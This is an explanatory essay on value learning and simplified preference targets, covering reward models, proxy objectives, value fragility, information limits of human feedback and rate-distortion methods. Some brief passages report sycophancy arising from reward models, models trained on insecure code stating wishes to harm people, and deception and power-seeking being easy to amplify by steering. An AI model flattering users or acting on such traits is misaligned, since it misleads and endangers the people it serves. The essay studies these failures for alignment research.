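# Deliberately learning a simplified approximation of human preferences, and what gets lost

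## What is a simplified preference target, and why would anyone aim for one?

A simplified preference target is a reduced version of what people want, which an AI system learns and pursues in place of the whole. The idea belongs to value learning, the attempt to build machines that learn what people care about from evidence, so that programmers don't have to write it all down. In *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released a paper on the problem by Nate Soares and gave the usual motive: a superintelligent machine would act as its makers programmed it, and the program could be a poor match for what they intended.

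A value learner is any system that infers what people want from evidence such as choices, ratings or text, and acts on the result. Its target is what it tries to learn, which may be their full preferences, with every qualification and exception, or a simpler approximation.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth distinguishes true utility from a proxy for it. He describes the world as a list of features, each a measurable aspect of an outcome that people may care about, such as one person's well-being or the amount of beauty. True utility takes the whole list and returns a score for how good the outcome is. This is an idealised score, the one that the people concerned would give on full consideration, and Neth presumes that true utility is too complicated for anyone to write down. A proxy is the simplified function that the system learns and pursues instead.

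Step count is a useful proxy for health because a wristband can measure it and a higher count usually goes with better health. But someone who walks on a sprained ankle to reach ten thousand steps raises the count while harming their health. Decision theorists use the term "regret" for the health lost by following the count.

### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

Chat assistants are the value learners that most people have used. Developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that predicts which outputs people prefer and gives each a score. They then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, calls reward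 models "proxy objectives", and they are proxies in the sense above.

To get from comparisons to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B grows with the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

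*Lecture 2* of Lambert's course, which accompanies the book, gives two one-sentence answers to why the sky is blue. One describes how air molecules scatter blue light more than red, and the other mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff". Suppose the reward model scores them 2 and 0. The formula gives $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$, a prediction that about 88 judgements in 100 will favour the scattering answer. Scores of 102 and 100 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. The training penalty is $-\ln 0.88 \approx 0.13$ if a person picks the scattering answer and about 2.13 if they pick the other, in which case training moves the two scores closer together.

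The calculation also works in reverse, from choices to scores. If people favour one answer over another in 75 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting scores differ by $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$.

Lambert describes the formula as "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". Even scores that fit people's choices perfectly would not fully capture their preferences, because people can choose in haste or ignorance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise distinguishes the reward model, which approximates human preferences, from the true reward, which is unobserved.

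### What is in short supply

The most obvious shortage is data. People care about far more than their actions reveal, so a learner has to predict the rest from a small sample, which de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the value generalization problem. Lambert gives about a million prompts as an example number for the preference stage of training, which is small compared with the range of situations a widely used assistant meets. De Font-Reaulx is hopeful, arguing that human values have a rational structure that lets a learner infer some values from others. If that is right, a learner can get more from a small sample than its size suggests.

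Model capacity is a separate limit. A typical reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns the network's internal description of an answer into one number. If two answers differ in a way the description leaves out, the difference cannot affect the score, however many people pointed it out.

Another reason to simplify is that human attention is limited. Careful judgement is expensive and much harder to collect than text or clicks. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, puts a typical contract for human preference data at around $500,000, with much of the early work thrown away while buyer and supplier settle what they want. Somebody also has to notice when a learned target has gone wrong, and it is easier to notice a gap in a short list of aims than in a network with billions of parameters.

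These shortages need different remedies. Enlarging the network does not make up for failing to ask people the relevant question, and if the network cannot represent the answer, collecting another million comparisons will not help.

### Ways of simplifying

The crudest way to simplify a preference target is to drop features. Neth calls the result a subset proxy, because it depends on only some of the features that determine true utility. For example, a university department that wants good research uses a subset proxy if it counts publications. The count leaves out originality and significance, so a department that cares only about the count can publish many variations of one paper.

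A target can also keep every feature but use rougher weights, which makes it a tradeoff proxy. Neth notes that where true utility is $\alpha x + \beta y$ and nobody knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$, one might settle for $x + y$. A family choosing a flat does this when it scores price, light and distance to school out of ten and adds up the scores, although distance to school matters to them three times as much as light. Separate theorems cover subset and tradeoff proxies, which can go wrong in different ways.

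A third method is to treat different outcomes as equal, as pass marks and hotel stars do. Two four-star hotels may have little in common, but the rating doesn't distinguish them. Preference data is simplified in a similar way before training. In early work on Claude, Anthropic had people rate their preference between two answers on an eight-point scale, from one being far better to the other being far better. Lambert reports that in practice almost everyone reduces such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected", so strong and faint preferences are recorded the same way.

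Averaging over people loses a different kind of information. The 75 per cent result could mean that each person picks the first answer three times out of four, or that three-quarters of people firmly prefer it and a quarter firmly do not. The pooled comparisons look the same in both cases, so the reward model learns the same score difference of 1.1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes how, under such disagreement, reward learning can act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule for weighing people's interests against one another that nobody deliberately chose.

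Sometimes pooling erases the preferences altogether. Three friends are choosing a restaurant:

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Italian | Thai | Greek |
| Ben | Thai | Greek | Italian |
| Cleo | Greek | Italian | Thai |

Two of the three prefer Italian to Thai, two prefer Thai to Greek, and two prefer Greek to Italian. To match a two-thirds majority, the Bradley-Terry model needs a score gap of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for each pair. These gaps would add up to 2.08, but score differences around any loop must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three restaurants the same score, as if nobody had a preference.

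Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a loop like this to show that the last two kinds of simplification trade off against each other. They prove that a reward model's avoidable error splits exactly into two parts, one from lumping together answers that people would distinguish and the other from forcing a single scale onto people who disagree. A finer internal description reduces the lumping error but exposes more loops. In their experiments, on synthetic data and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at a middling level of detail, so more detail is not always better, at least when one scale has to serve everyone.

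The most drastic option is to replace preferences with another goal. Governments that want their people to live well steer by GDP, which is less a part of living well than something that tends to accompany it. In Neth's terms, the proxy and true utility may share no features, so the approach relies on a correlation between them. The replacement goal need not be a measurement. Parents who leave a babysitter with house rules are asking for something easier to learn and check than everything they want for the child. An AI developer might likewise ask a system to follow instructions or keep within the law.

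### On purpose and by accident

Every current reward model already simplifies, usually in several of these ways at once. Lambert lists what the single score has to represent: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the design of the labelling interface. The mathematical justification for using one number is a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947. It guarantees that a single utility function can represent someone's preferences if they meet a few conditions, such as being complete and never circular. In Lambert's view, essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF. Preferences change during labelling and depend on how the question is framed, and on complex matters even one person's preferences can be circular.

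Most of these losses were unchosen side effects of the method, but Meta chose one deliberately. When it trained Llama 2, it used the strength of each preference. If an annotator rated one answer 5 and the other 2, the training formula required a wider gap between the answers' scores than if the ratings had been close. The Llama 3 team removed this requirement because its benefit shrank as the team scaled up the data. The team knew what it was discarding and had some idea of its value, but it judged that value by whether the model improved, and a detail that doesn't improve the model can still matter a great deal to somebody.

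Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, describe the general hope behind deliberate simplification, which is that although people find it extremely hard to specify what they want, an imperfect encoding might capture enough for any system trained on it to act well. They regard RLHF as one such partial encoding. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, start from the stronger premise that human preferences are too complex to codify at all, so AI systems will have misspecified objectives whatever anyone intends. If so, a learner that tries to capture every preference will also fall short, in places that nobody chose and perhaps nobody has noticed.

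A learner with limited data or capacity may do better by aiming for a simplified version of human preferences. There is a statistical reason for this. Given ten noisy measurements, a straight line will often predict the eleventh better than a wavy curve drawn through all ten, even when the true relationship is slightly curved. Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, quantifies a related tradeoff between the number of bits used and the accuracy they allow.

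The other question is whether simplification tends to discard the morally important part of human preferences. Software that compresses a photograph can drop detail that viewers rarely notice is gone. But a consideration that comes up in only one of ten thousand comparisons between options might still be the one people would least forgive a machine for ignoring.

### Is value fragile?

That worry goes back to the blog essay *Value is Fragile*, in which Yudkowsky (2009) argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. His argument rests on imagined minds that have all but one piece of human value. A mind without boredom would find one superb experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind knows which feelings people most enjoy but not that the feelings should be about something real, so it feels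 that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third lacks only the value of conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries but nobody is there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky says he does not know whether such a mind is possible.

Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent system would not restore a missing value, because it would have no standard by which the omission counted as a mistake. The human taste for novelty is a particular product of evolution. Most systems that maximise something would explore for as long as exploring was useful, then repeat the best thing they had found.

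Yudkowsky acknowledges that this argument is incomplete and says that a full defence would include most of his earlier posts. His thesis is also narrower than its slogan, "A single blow and all value shatters". He claims only that more than one such blow exists, and grants that value would survive some others.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that the examples bear on the errors a trained system would make. Grace writes that they show that "value is not resilient to having components of it moved to zero". One could call human faces fragile on the same evidence, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. Yet networks trained on photographs rarely leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, and Grace thinks people make the same kind of mistake when they try to write down human values from memory and forget boredom. A system that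 learned from many examples would be slightly wrong in many places. Grace adds that people's values probably differ even after long reflection, so the target is a range of acceptable values, but concedes that nobody knows how close is close enough.

The comparison with faces is weak in one respect. A face generator produces typical faces, whereas a powerful system pursuing a proxy does something much more like searching every possible picture for the one that scores highest on the generator's measure of what a face is. Small errors that never show in typical cases could matter a good deal in extreme ones.

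Grace's reply also defends some simplifications better than others. Using rough weights is close to the case Grace describes, when asking whether an AI that valued satisfaction a little too highly relative to joy would really be a disaster. The reply is a weaker defense of dropping features, which sets components of value to zero. A designer who does this on purpose is in the same position as the child drawing from memory, and needs to know which components can be left out without destroying value. Yudkowsky's essay grants that some can, but doesn't explain how to identify them.

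## How much about human preferences can feedback convey?

A designer who wants to capture human preferences in full can learn them only slowly from human feedback. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question. Ten perfectly informative choices could single out one value system from $2^{10} = 1024$ candidates. One comparison for each of the million prompts in Lambert's example would carry at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, which is less than most phone photographs.

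Most choices convey less than one bit. If a reward model can already predict a person's pick with 88 per cent confidence, as in the example of the two answers about the blue sky, seeing the pick adds only 0.53 bits on average. Mistakes reduce the information even more. Someone who picks the answer they would endorse on reflection only three times out of four conveys at most 0.19 bits per choice about what they would endorse.

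Richer feedback can carry more information. A rating on Anthropic's eight-point scale could carry up to three bits, and a written explanation could carry many more, but only if the person has worked out something to report.

### A floor under the error

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models the person giving feedback as a channel with two stages. Their values $U$ shape an internal judgement $H$, which they then express as feedback $Y$, such as a click or a rating. The learner sees the feedback and the context, but not the judgement. Each stage has a capacity, the most information it can pass on, and the whole channel can pass on no more than the stage with the lower capacity. Cao calls this limit, averaged over contexts, the total capacity $C$. A longer rating form increases only the capacity of the expression stage, so it does not help if judgement is the bottleneck.

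Cao then constructs a set of $M$ equally likely value systems, each paired with an action that suits it. Losses run from 0 to 1. The matching action costs at most $\varepsilon$, and an action that suits a different value system costs at least $\varepsilon + \Delta$, so $\Delta$ is the least extra cost of confusing two value systems. The learner's risk $R$, its average loss, then has a floor:

$$R \ge (\varepsilon+\Delta)\left(1 - \frac{C + \log 2}{\log M}\right)$$

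Here $\log M$ is the information needed to single out one value system. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the chance of picking the wrong one is at least the value of the large bracket, and every wrong pick results in a loss of at least $\varepsilon + \Delta$. If the bracket is negative, the lower bound is zero.

With logarithms to base 2, $\log 2$ is one bit, and singling out one of 1024 value systems takes ten bits. If the channel carries four bits, the bracket is $1 - (4+1)/10 = 1/2$, and the floor is half of $\varepsilon + \Delta$. If a right pick has a loss of 0 and a wrong one has a loss of 1, the learner is wrong at least half the time. It could be wrong far more often. For example, if the four bits only sort the candidates into sixteen equal groups of 64, a guess within the group is wrong 63 times in 64. Lowering the floor to a tenth of $\varepsilon +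 \Delta$ takes eight bits of capacity, or 17 if there are about a million value systems.

The number of labels does not appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot reduce the risk below the floor. That conclusion depends on the set-up, in which each piece of feedback concerns a freshly drawn value system. The learner can use earlier labels to learn how to interpret feedback, but they contain no information about the values behind the current piece. Three independent four-bit answers from one person with stable values could carry twelve bits in total, enough to remove the floor in the example. But more answers would not help if the information were lost in the person's judgement. If their settled view keeps only four bits of what they would think on full consideration, asking them a thousand times would recover the same four bits.

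The floor also depends on the constructed set, because real value systems may not be equally likely or call for clearly different actions. In Cao's treatment of rankings, for example, two rankings of ten options can differ on just one of the 45 pairs, so confusing them guarantees a loss of only 1/45, half of which is about 0.01. Cao does not measure $C$ or $M$ for people, so the theorem establishes what kind of limit exists but not how severe it is.

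Cao also distinguishes between what a model learns from feedback about people's values and what it learns about the quirks of the people and the feedback procedure. The channel's capacity limits only the first. Once a model has learned all it can about values from the feedback, further training can only fit the quirks. Cao suggests this helps explain sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to flatter and agree with users.

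### Hard because close, or hard because hidden

One such quirk is that people notice some differences more readily than others. They can check an answer's fluency, length and confidence at a glance, but finding a subtle error takes work. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, builds this into the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\eta + \beta\delta)}}$$

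The gap $\delta$ is the difference in value the person would find after taking in everything relevant. The multiplier $\beta$ measures how much of that gap they notice, and $\eta$ is any habitual bias, such as favouring the answer on the left.

Suppose 55 per cent of people prefer one answer and there is no habitual lean, so $\beta\delta = 0.2$. If $\beta$ is 1, the true gap is 0.2, and Xing calls the comparison "hard because close". If $\beta$ is 0.05, the true gap is 4, large enough to win 98 per cent of comparisons at full attention, and the comparison is "hard because hidden". For example, two pieces of medical advice might read equally well even though one contains a dangerous dose. A standard reward model learns a gap of 0.2 whether $\beta$ is 1 or 0.05.

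To decide which of two answers is better when the difference is hidden, a learner needs on the order of $1/(\beta^2\delta^2)$ labels, where $\beta$ is the attention paid to the difference and $\delta$ is the size of the gap. A tenfold increase in attention therefore reduces the number of labels needed about a hundredfold. For a gap of 1 and 95 per cent reliability, Xing's bound requires at least 324 labels when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 32,400 when it is 0.01. When $\beta$ is zero, no number of labels is enough.

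Labels from a near-even vote can convey very little about people's preferences, even though each is unpredictable enough to seem to carry a full bit. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the gap is equally likely to be 1 in either direction, a label carries only about 0.0018 bits about which answer is better. A million such comparisons would convey at most about 1,800 bits about people's values.

Xing also proves a lower bound of the same form as Cao's, but replaces the fixed capacity $C$ with a running total of the information in each label. Here all the labels concern the same underlying values, so adding more does help, at a rate that depends on how much attention each label received.

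Low attention does no other harm if it is equally low everywhere, because it shrinks every score by the same factor. Uneven attention can change the ranking. Xing gives an example with three options, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. With one choice of attention levels, people vote as follows:

| Comparison | True gap | Share choosing the better option |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 60% |
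| A against C | 2 | 60% |
| B against C | 1 | 88% |

The majority picks the better option in every pair, so the preferences don't form a loop like the one among the three friends choosing a restaurant. But if each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B first. B's lopsided win over C raises its score, while A's larger advantage over C raises A's score less because fewer voters noticed it. More votes in the same proportions would not change the ranking.

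Xing looked for signs of this in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed language models and vote for the better answer. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Loops that no single scale can represent made up 4.2 per cent of the variation in the votes. In simulations where a single scale was correct, chance alone produced 2.5 per cent on average, and fewer than one in a hundred reached 4.2 per cent. The excess was largest for coding questions, where judging an answer may take more attention.

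This is modest evidence. A single score per model still accounts for nearly all the variation, and after allowing for noise it loses only about 0.0013 bits per vote. Xing notes that pooling votes from different people and different prompts could also produce loops, so attention may not be the cause.

The test would also miss distortions that fit a single scale. If voters favor confident prose, each model's score includes a bonus for its confidence, and the scores are still consistent with one another. Xing proves that if voters' biases are unrestricted, the observed choices are compatible with every possible set of true values.

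### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this rule does not recover preferences from behaviour. They assume the learner knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, which no real system does. The learner must split this behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Any reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

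For example, someone who eats lunch at noon every day may want to do so and be perfectly good at getting what they want. They may instead hate it and be perfectly bad at avoiding it, or they may want nothing and just be following a routine. Observing more lunches cannot show which explanation is correct. Without further assumptions, whatever an AI system does on the person's behalf, its regret will be at least half the worst possible under at least one candidate reward function.

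Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. All three accounts of lunch are close to the minimum length, because each needs only a description of the behaviour and a short extra instruction. Reversing the sign of both the wants and the planner in the correct explanation gives another that is almost exactly as simple. A system that settled on this reversed explanation would work towards the opposite of what the person wanted.

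"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" argues, but does not prove, that the correct explanation of a person's behaviour is longer than the degenerate ones. A faithful account of someone's values has to specify their biases in detail. For instance, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so an account has to settle many questions that behaviour leaves open. The results assume that explanations are written in a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen explanation short. Even if the correct explanation turns out to be simple, its mirror image is still a problem, because reversing both a person's preferences and the way they act on them predicts the same behaviour and adds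 almost no length.

So a designer looking for a simplified target cannot rely only on brevity, because the shortest account of what people do may leave out what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which it cannot get from behaviour alone. The Bradley-Terry model includes one such assumption, that people choose the better option more often than not. This rules out the mirror image, but also the systematic errors that people make.

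People routinely work out what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions. They also write at length about one another's wishes and mistakes, and language models learn from this writing. Taking it at face value is also an assumption, but a fairly natural one.

### Selecting from what a model already knows

Feedback may not need to describe human values to a pretrained model, only to select among concepts that the model acquired from text. Selecting can take very little information. A diner can order any dish from a menu of 64 with six bits, because the kitchen already has the recipe. Some evidence suggests that pretrained models do have the relevant concepts. *Uncovering latent human wellbeing in LLM embeddings* reports that a model with no preference training had accuracy on questions about human wellbeing comparable to the 74.6 per cent of an older model trained on the full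 set of examples.

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a language model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it which format to use. They had turned a pretrained model into a strong instruction follower with 1,000 examples. Critics, including Lambert, objected that performance often keeps improving long after the first few examples.

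Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, addressed the dispute by measuring how short a program can be and still bring a pretrained model to a given level on a task. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised a 32-billion-parameter model to 72.2 per cent on school maths problems, while none of the pretrained models they tested had started above 29.6 per cent. For a 7-billion-parameter model, reaching the best performance took about 5 million bits in maths and 25 million in following instructions. These lengths are upper limits, since shorter programs may exist.

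In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a model's score on the same kind of maths problems from 76 to 91 per cent with an even smaller change, adjusting just 13 numbers (208 bits in all). They suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers.

Neither result shows that a few hundred bits of feedback would be enough, because the size of the final message doesn't include the feedback used to find it. Morris and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the set, so they used about 90,000 right-or-wrong marks to find 208 bits. The marks were also reliable, since each problem had a known answer. Neither team tested human values, and Morris and colleagues caution that their finding may not extend beyond maths.

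How short a message can be also depends on what the receiver already knows. The blog post *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* argues that if people's values vary along only a few dimensions, a learner may need about 200 times fewer examples of their behaviour. As further evidence that values are simple, a commenter cited findings that one or a few directions in a model's internal activity often control good and bad conduct. Another commenter replied that a model probably has a direction for elephants too, but that sending its coordinates to an alien who had never heard of elephants would explain nothing. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) accounts for the receiver's knowledge by defining information as only the bits a receiver needs in addition to the pretrained model, so a low count is good news only if the model's existing concept of goodness is a good one.

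Selection seems to work on character as well as on maths. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. In some of the experiments they cite, models trained to write insecure code also produced statements about wanting to harm people, although the training examples contained no such statements. The effect disappeared when researchers changed the prompts to request insecure code explicitly. Marks and colleagues explain that writing insecure code is evidence of a malicious character only when nobody asked for it.

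Because feedback needs so few examples, it can also easily select the wrong thing. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that ten examples were enough to locate the internal direction for a behaviour, and that deception and power-seeking were among the easiest behaviours to amplify. It is also unclear how long selection will remain a good description of what feedback does. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, which summarises the work by Marks and colleagues, raises the possibility that longer and more intensive training after pretraining will make models less like the characters they learned from text.

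Pretraining helps most with the bulk of human values, for which a model already has sound concepts that a little feedback can pick out. It helps less when two concepts agree on almost everything. Suppose that strict honesty and honesty with an exception for comforting lies disagree in one comparison out of 10,000, and that raters give those comparisons a tenth of their full attention. With a gap of 1, the learner needs at least 324 of these comparisons under Xing's bound, and collecting that many would take more than three million random comparisons. If raters also lean towards the comforting answer, the labels can favour the wrong concept, and more labels then only make the learner more confident in it.

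A designer who knew where the two concepts diverged could ask about those cases directly and give raters time to think. With raters' full attention, the minimum falls from 324 comparisons to four. But the designer has to find those cases first, and a near-even vote doesn't show whether a difference is hidden or absent.

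## When does aiming at a simpler target give better results?

When feedback is scarce, a learner that tries to estimate everything people care about can end up further from their preferences than one that leaves some of it out. A textbook calculation shows when this happens. Suppose a person's rating of an outcome is a weighted sum of its features, plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The features are independent, each with variance 1. The learner sees $n$ ratings, estimates the weights and predicts how the person would rate new outcomes.

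Noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in $n$ ratings makes each estimated weight slightly wrong, which adds about $\sigma^2/n$ to the average squared error of the predictions. Dropping a feature means treating its weight $w$ as zero, which adds $w^2$ instead. If $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $w = 0.1$, dropping the feature adds 0.01 however many ratings the learner has. Keeping it adds 0.02 with 50 ratings and 0.005 with 200, so the learner should drop the feature at 50 ratings and keep it at 200.

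A simpler target helps more when there are many minor features. Suppose three features have a weight of 1 and twelve have a weight of 0.1. With 50 ratings, estimating all fifteen weights gives an error of about 0.30, while estimating the big three and dropping the rest gives 0.18. With 200 ratings, the errors are 0.075 and 0.135, so it becomes better to include the minor features as the data grows.

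In practice the learner doesn't know which weights are small. An estimate from 50 ratings is typically off by about 0.14, so a feature that looks negligible could have a weight of 0.3, and dropping it would add 0.09 to the prediction error. The learner can do better by keeping the feature but shrinking its estimated weight towards zero. In the example with 50 ratings, multiplying the estimate by a third adds about 0.007 to the error, less than either dropping the feature or using the raw estimate. A learner with a realistic idea of how large such weights tend to be can therefore keep every feature and, on average, predict at least as well as one that drops some. The argument for dropping features outright has to rest on factors outside this calculation, such as the expense of asking people and the limits on what a system can store.

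### What accuracy costs in bits

The central quantity in rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon set out in 1959, is the rate-distortion function:

$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat{x}\mid x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(x,\hat{x})]\,\le\, D} I(X;\hat{X})$$

$X$ is the original, such as a person's full preferences, and $\hat{X}$ is the simplified version. The distortion $d$ measures the error from using $\hat{X}$ in place of $X$. The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits of information that $\hat{X}$ carries about $X$. $R(D)$ is the fewest bits that keep the average distortion at or below $D$.

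Suppose someone has 1,000 yes-or-no preferences, each equally likely to go either way and unrelated to the others. If distortion is the share of answers that the simplified version gets wrong, the function has a simple formula, and it gives these values:

| Bits kept | Wrong answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 |
| 919 | 10 |
| 714 | 50 |
| 500 | 110 |
| 189 | 250 |
| 0 | 500 |

The first 189 bits remove 250 errors, while the last 81 remove only ten. Every rate-distortion function has this general shape. It falls as the tolerated error grows, and it is convex, so each further reduction in error takes at least as many bits as the previous one of the same size. It is convex because anyone with two compression schemes can use one for some questions and the other for the rest. This achieves every combination of bits and error on the straight line between the two schemes, so the best possible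 curve cannot rise above that line.

Leaving answers out is a poor way to compress in this example. With 500 bits, one could store half the answers and guess the rest, which would leave about 250 wrong. The best code leaves about 110 wrong. It works like a very long catalogue of complete answer sheets, from which one picks the sheet closest to the person's own, so each answer is probably right but not certain.

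### An agent that chooses its own target

Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, used the rate-distortion function to let a learning agent decide how much to learn. They worked with multi-armed bandits, a standard test problem named after slot machines, in which the agent chooses among arms with unknown average payouts. In each round it pulls one arm and sees its payout. The agent's regret is the payout it has missed by not always pulling the best arm.

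Thompson sampling is a popular method for bandits. The agent draws one possible world at random from its current beliefs, pulls the arm that would be best in that world, and updates its beliefs. This works well with a few arms, but with hundreds there is nearly always an untested arm that might be the best, so the agent spends a long time trying new ones.

In 2018 Russo and Van Roy had proposed a remedy, which was to look for a satisficing arm, one that is good enough. If payouts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, finding an arm that pays more than 0.9 takes about ten tries on average, however many arms there are. But the designer had to specify in advance what counted as good enough, which is hard to do well without already knowing the environment. Arumugam and Van Roy's agent works this out for itself. It looks for the target with the lowest cost, where

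$$\text{cost} = I(\text{environment};\text{target}) + \beta\;\mathbb{E}\left[(\text{shortfall})^2\right]$$

The mutual information is the number of bits the agent must learn about the environment to identify the target. The shortfall is how much lower the target's average payout is than the best arm's. The designer sets only $\beta$, the number of bits worth learning to reduce the squared shortfall by one unit. Each value of $\beta$ corresponds to the point on the rate-distortion curve where the slope is $-\beta$.

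For example, take 250 arms with average payouts spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an agent that knows nothing yet about which arms are good. Three of the targets it could choose have these costs:

| Target | Bits needed | Squared shortfall | Cost at β = 1 | Cost at β = 100 | Cost at β = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best arm | 7.97 | 0 | 7.97 | 7.97 | 7.97 |
| Any of the best 25 | 3.32 | 0.0033 | 3.33 | 3.65 | 36.2 |
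| Any arm at all | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 32.9 | 3,294 |

A designer who cares little about payouts should let the agent pull arms at random, and one who cares enormously should have it look for the best arm. Between these extremes, having it look for any arm in the top tenth works better than either.

### Finding the cheapest target

The agent is not limited to a short list of targets. It finds the cheapest one with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Blahut and Arimoto published separately in 1972. The algorithm describes a target by the probability $p(a \mid e)$ of choosing action $a$ if the world is $e$. It starts with every action equally likely and alternates between two calculations:

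$$q(a) = \mathbb{E}_e\left[p(a \mid e)\right] \qquad\qquad p(a \mid e) \propto q(a)\, 2^{-\beta d(a,e)}$$

The left formula averages over the possible worlds to find how popular each action is overall. The right formula recalculates the choice in each world, favouring actions that are popular overall and have a small squared shortfall $d(a,e)$ in that world. Favouring popular actions saves bits because an action that is acceptable in many worlds can be chosen without knowing which world is real.

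Suppose a caterer's guest is equally likely to love or hate spicy food. A fiery curry scores 1 with a guest who loves spice and 0 with one who hates it, and a mild stew does the reverse. Noodles with chilli on the side score 0.8 with either. Matching the dish to the guest takes one bit of information, while serving the noodles takes none but leaves a squared shortfall of 0.04. If $\beta$, the weight on the squared shortfall, is 10, the total penalty is 1 for matching and 0.4 for the noodles. The algorithm starts by giving each dish a probability of a third. Over the first four rounds, the noodles' probability rises to 43, 53, 63 and then 72 per cent, and it continues towards 100. Above a $\beta$ of about 25, matching the dish to the guest becomes the better target.

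Arumugam and Van Roy's agent repeats this calculation in every round because the best target changes as it learns. The more it knows, the less additional information it needs to reach a more exact target. Suppose the guest asks for hot sauce and the caterer is now 95 per cent sure that the guest loves spice. Only 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain, so at a $\beta$ of 10, matching the dish to the guest gives a total of 0.29, which is lower than the total for the noodles.

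To choose an arm, the agent draws a set of possible worlds from its beliefs, computes the target, picks one of the worlds at random and pulls the arm that the target assigns to that world. If $\beta$ is very large, this is the same as Thompson sampling. If $\beta$ is zero, the agent chooses at random.

### What the agent gains

Arumugam and Van Roy prove a limit on the agent's expected regret over $T$ rounds:

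$$\text{regret} \le 2\sqrt{\Gamma\, T\, I} + 2T\epsilon$$

$I$ is the information needed to identify a target, and $\epsilon$ is the target's typical shortfall (the square root of its average squared shortfall). $\Gamma$ is an upper limit on the squared regret per bit learned about the target. The square-root term accounts for the regret from learning the target, and $2T\epsilon$ accounts for the regret from accepting its shortfall. If the designer sets $\beta$ to $T/\Gamma$, the bound holds for every possible target at once, so the designer doesn't have to know in advance which target is best.

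In the example with 250 arms, aiming for the top 25 instead of the best arm reduces the learning term by about 35 per cent, but the settling term adds about 0.11 per round. The learning term grows with the square root of $T$ and the settling term grows with $T$, so the simpler target has the better guarantee only over a short run. Similarly, in the rating example, a learner with more data should keep more features.

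The researchers tested the agent on bandits with up to 250 arms, using ten random seeds for each setting and 64 sampled worlds in each round. Some arms gave rewards of 0 or 1, and others gave rewards that varied around an average. At low values of $\beta$, the agent played almost at random. At intermediate values, it often settled on a good arm in fewer rounds than it would have needed to find the best one. At some values, it even found the best arm with less regret than Thompson sampling. Their explanation is that if the tolerated error is smaller than the squared gap between the best arm and the runner-up, an agent with a simplified target can still identify the best arm without learning some facts about the others.

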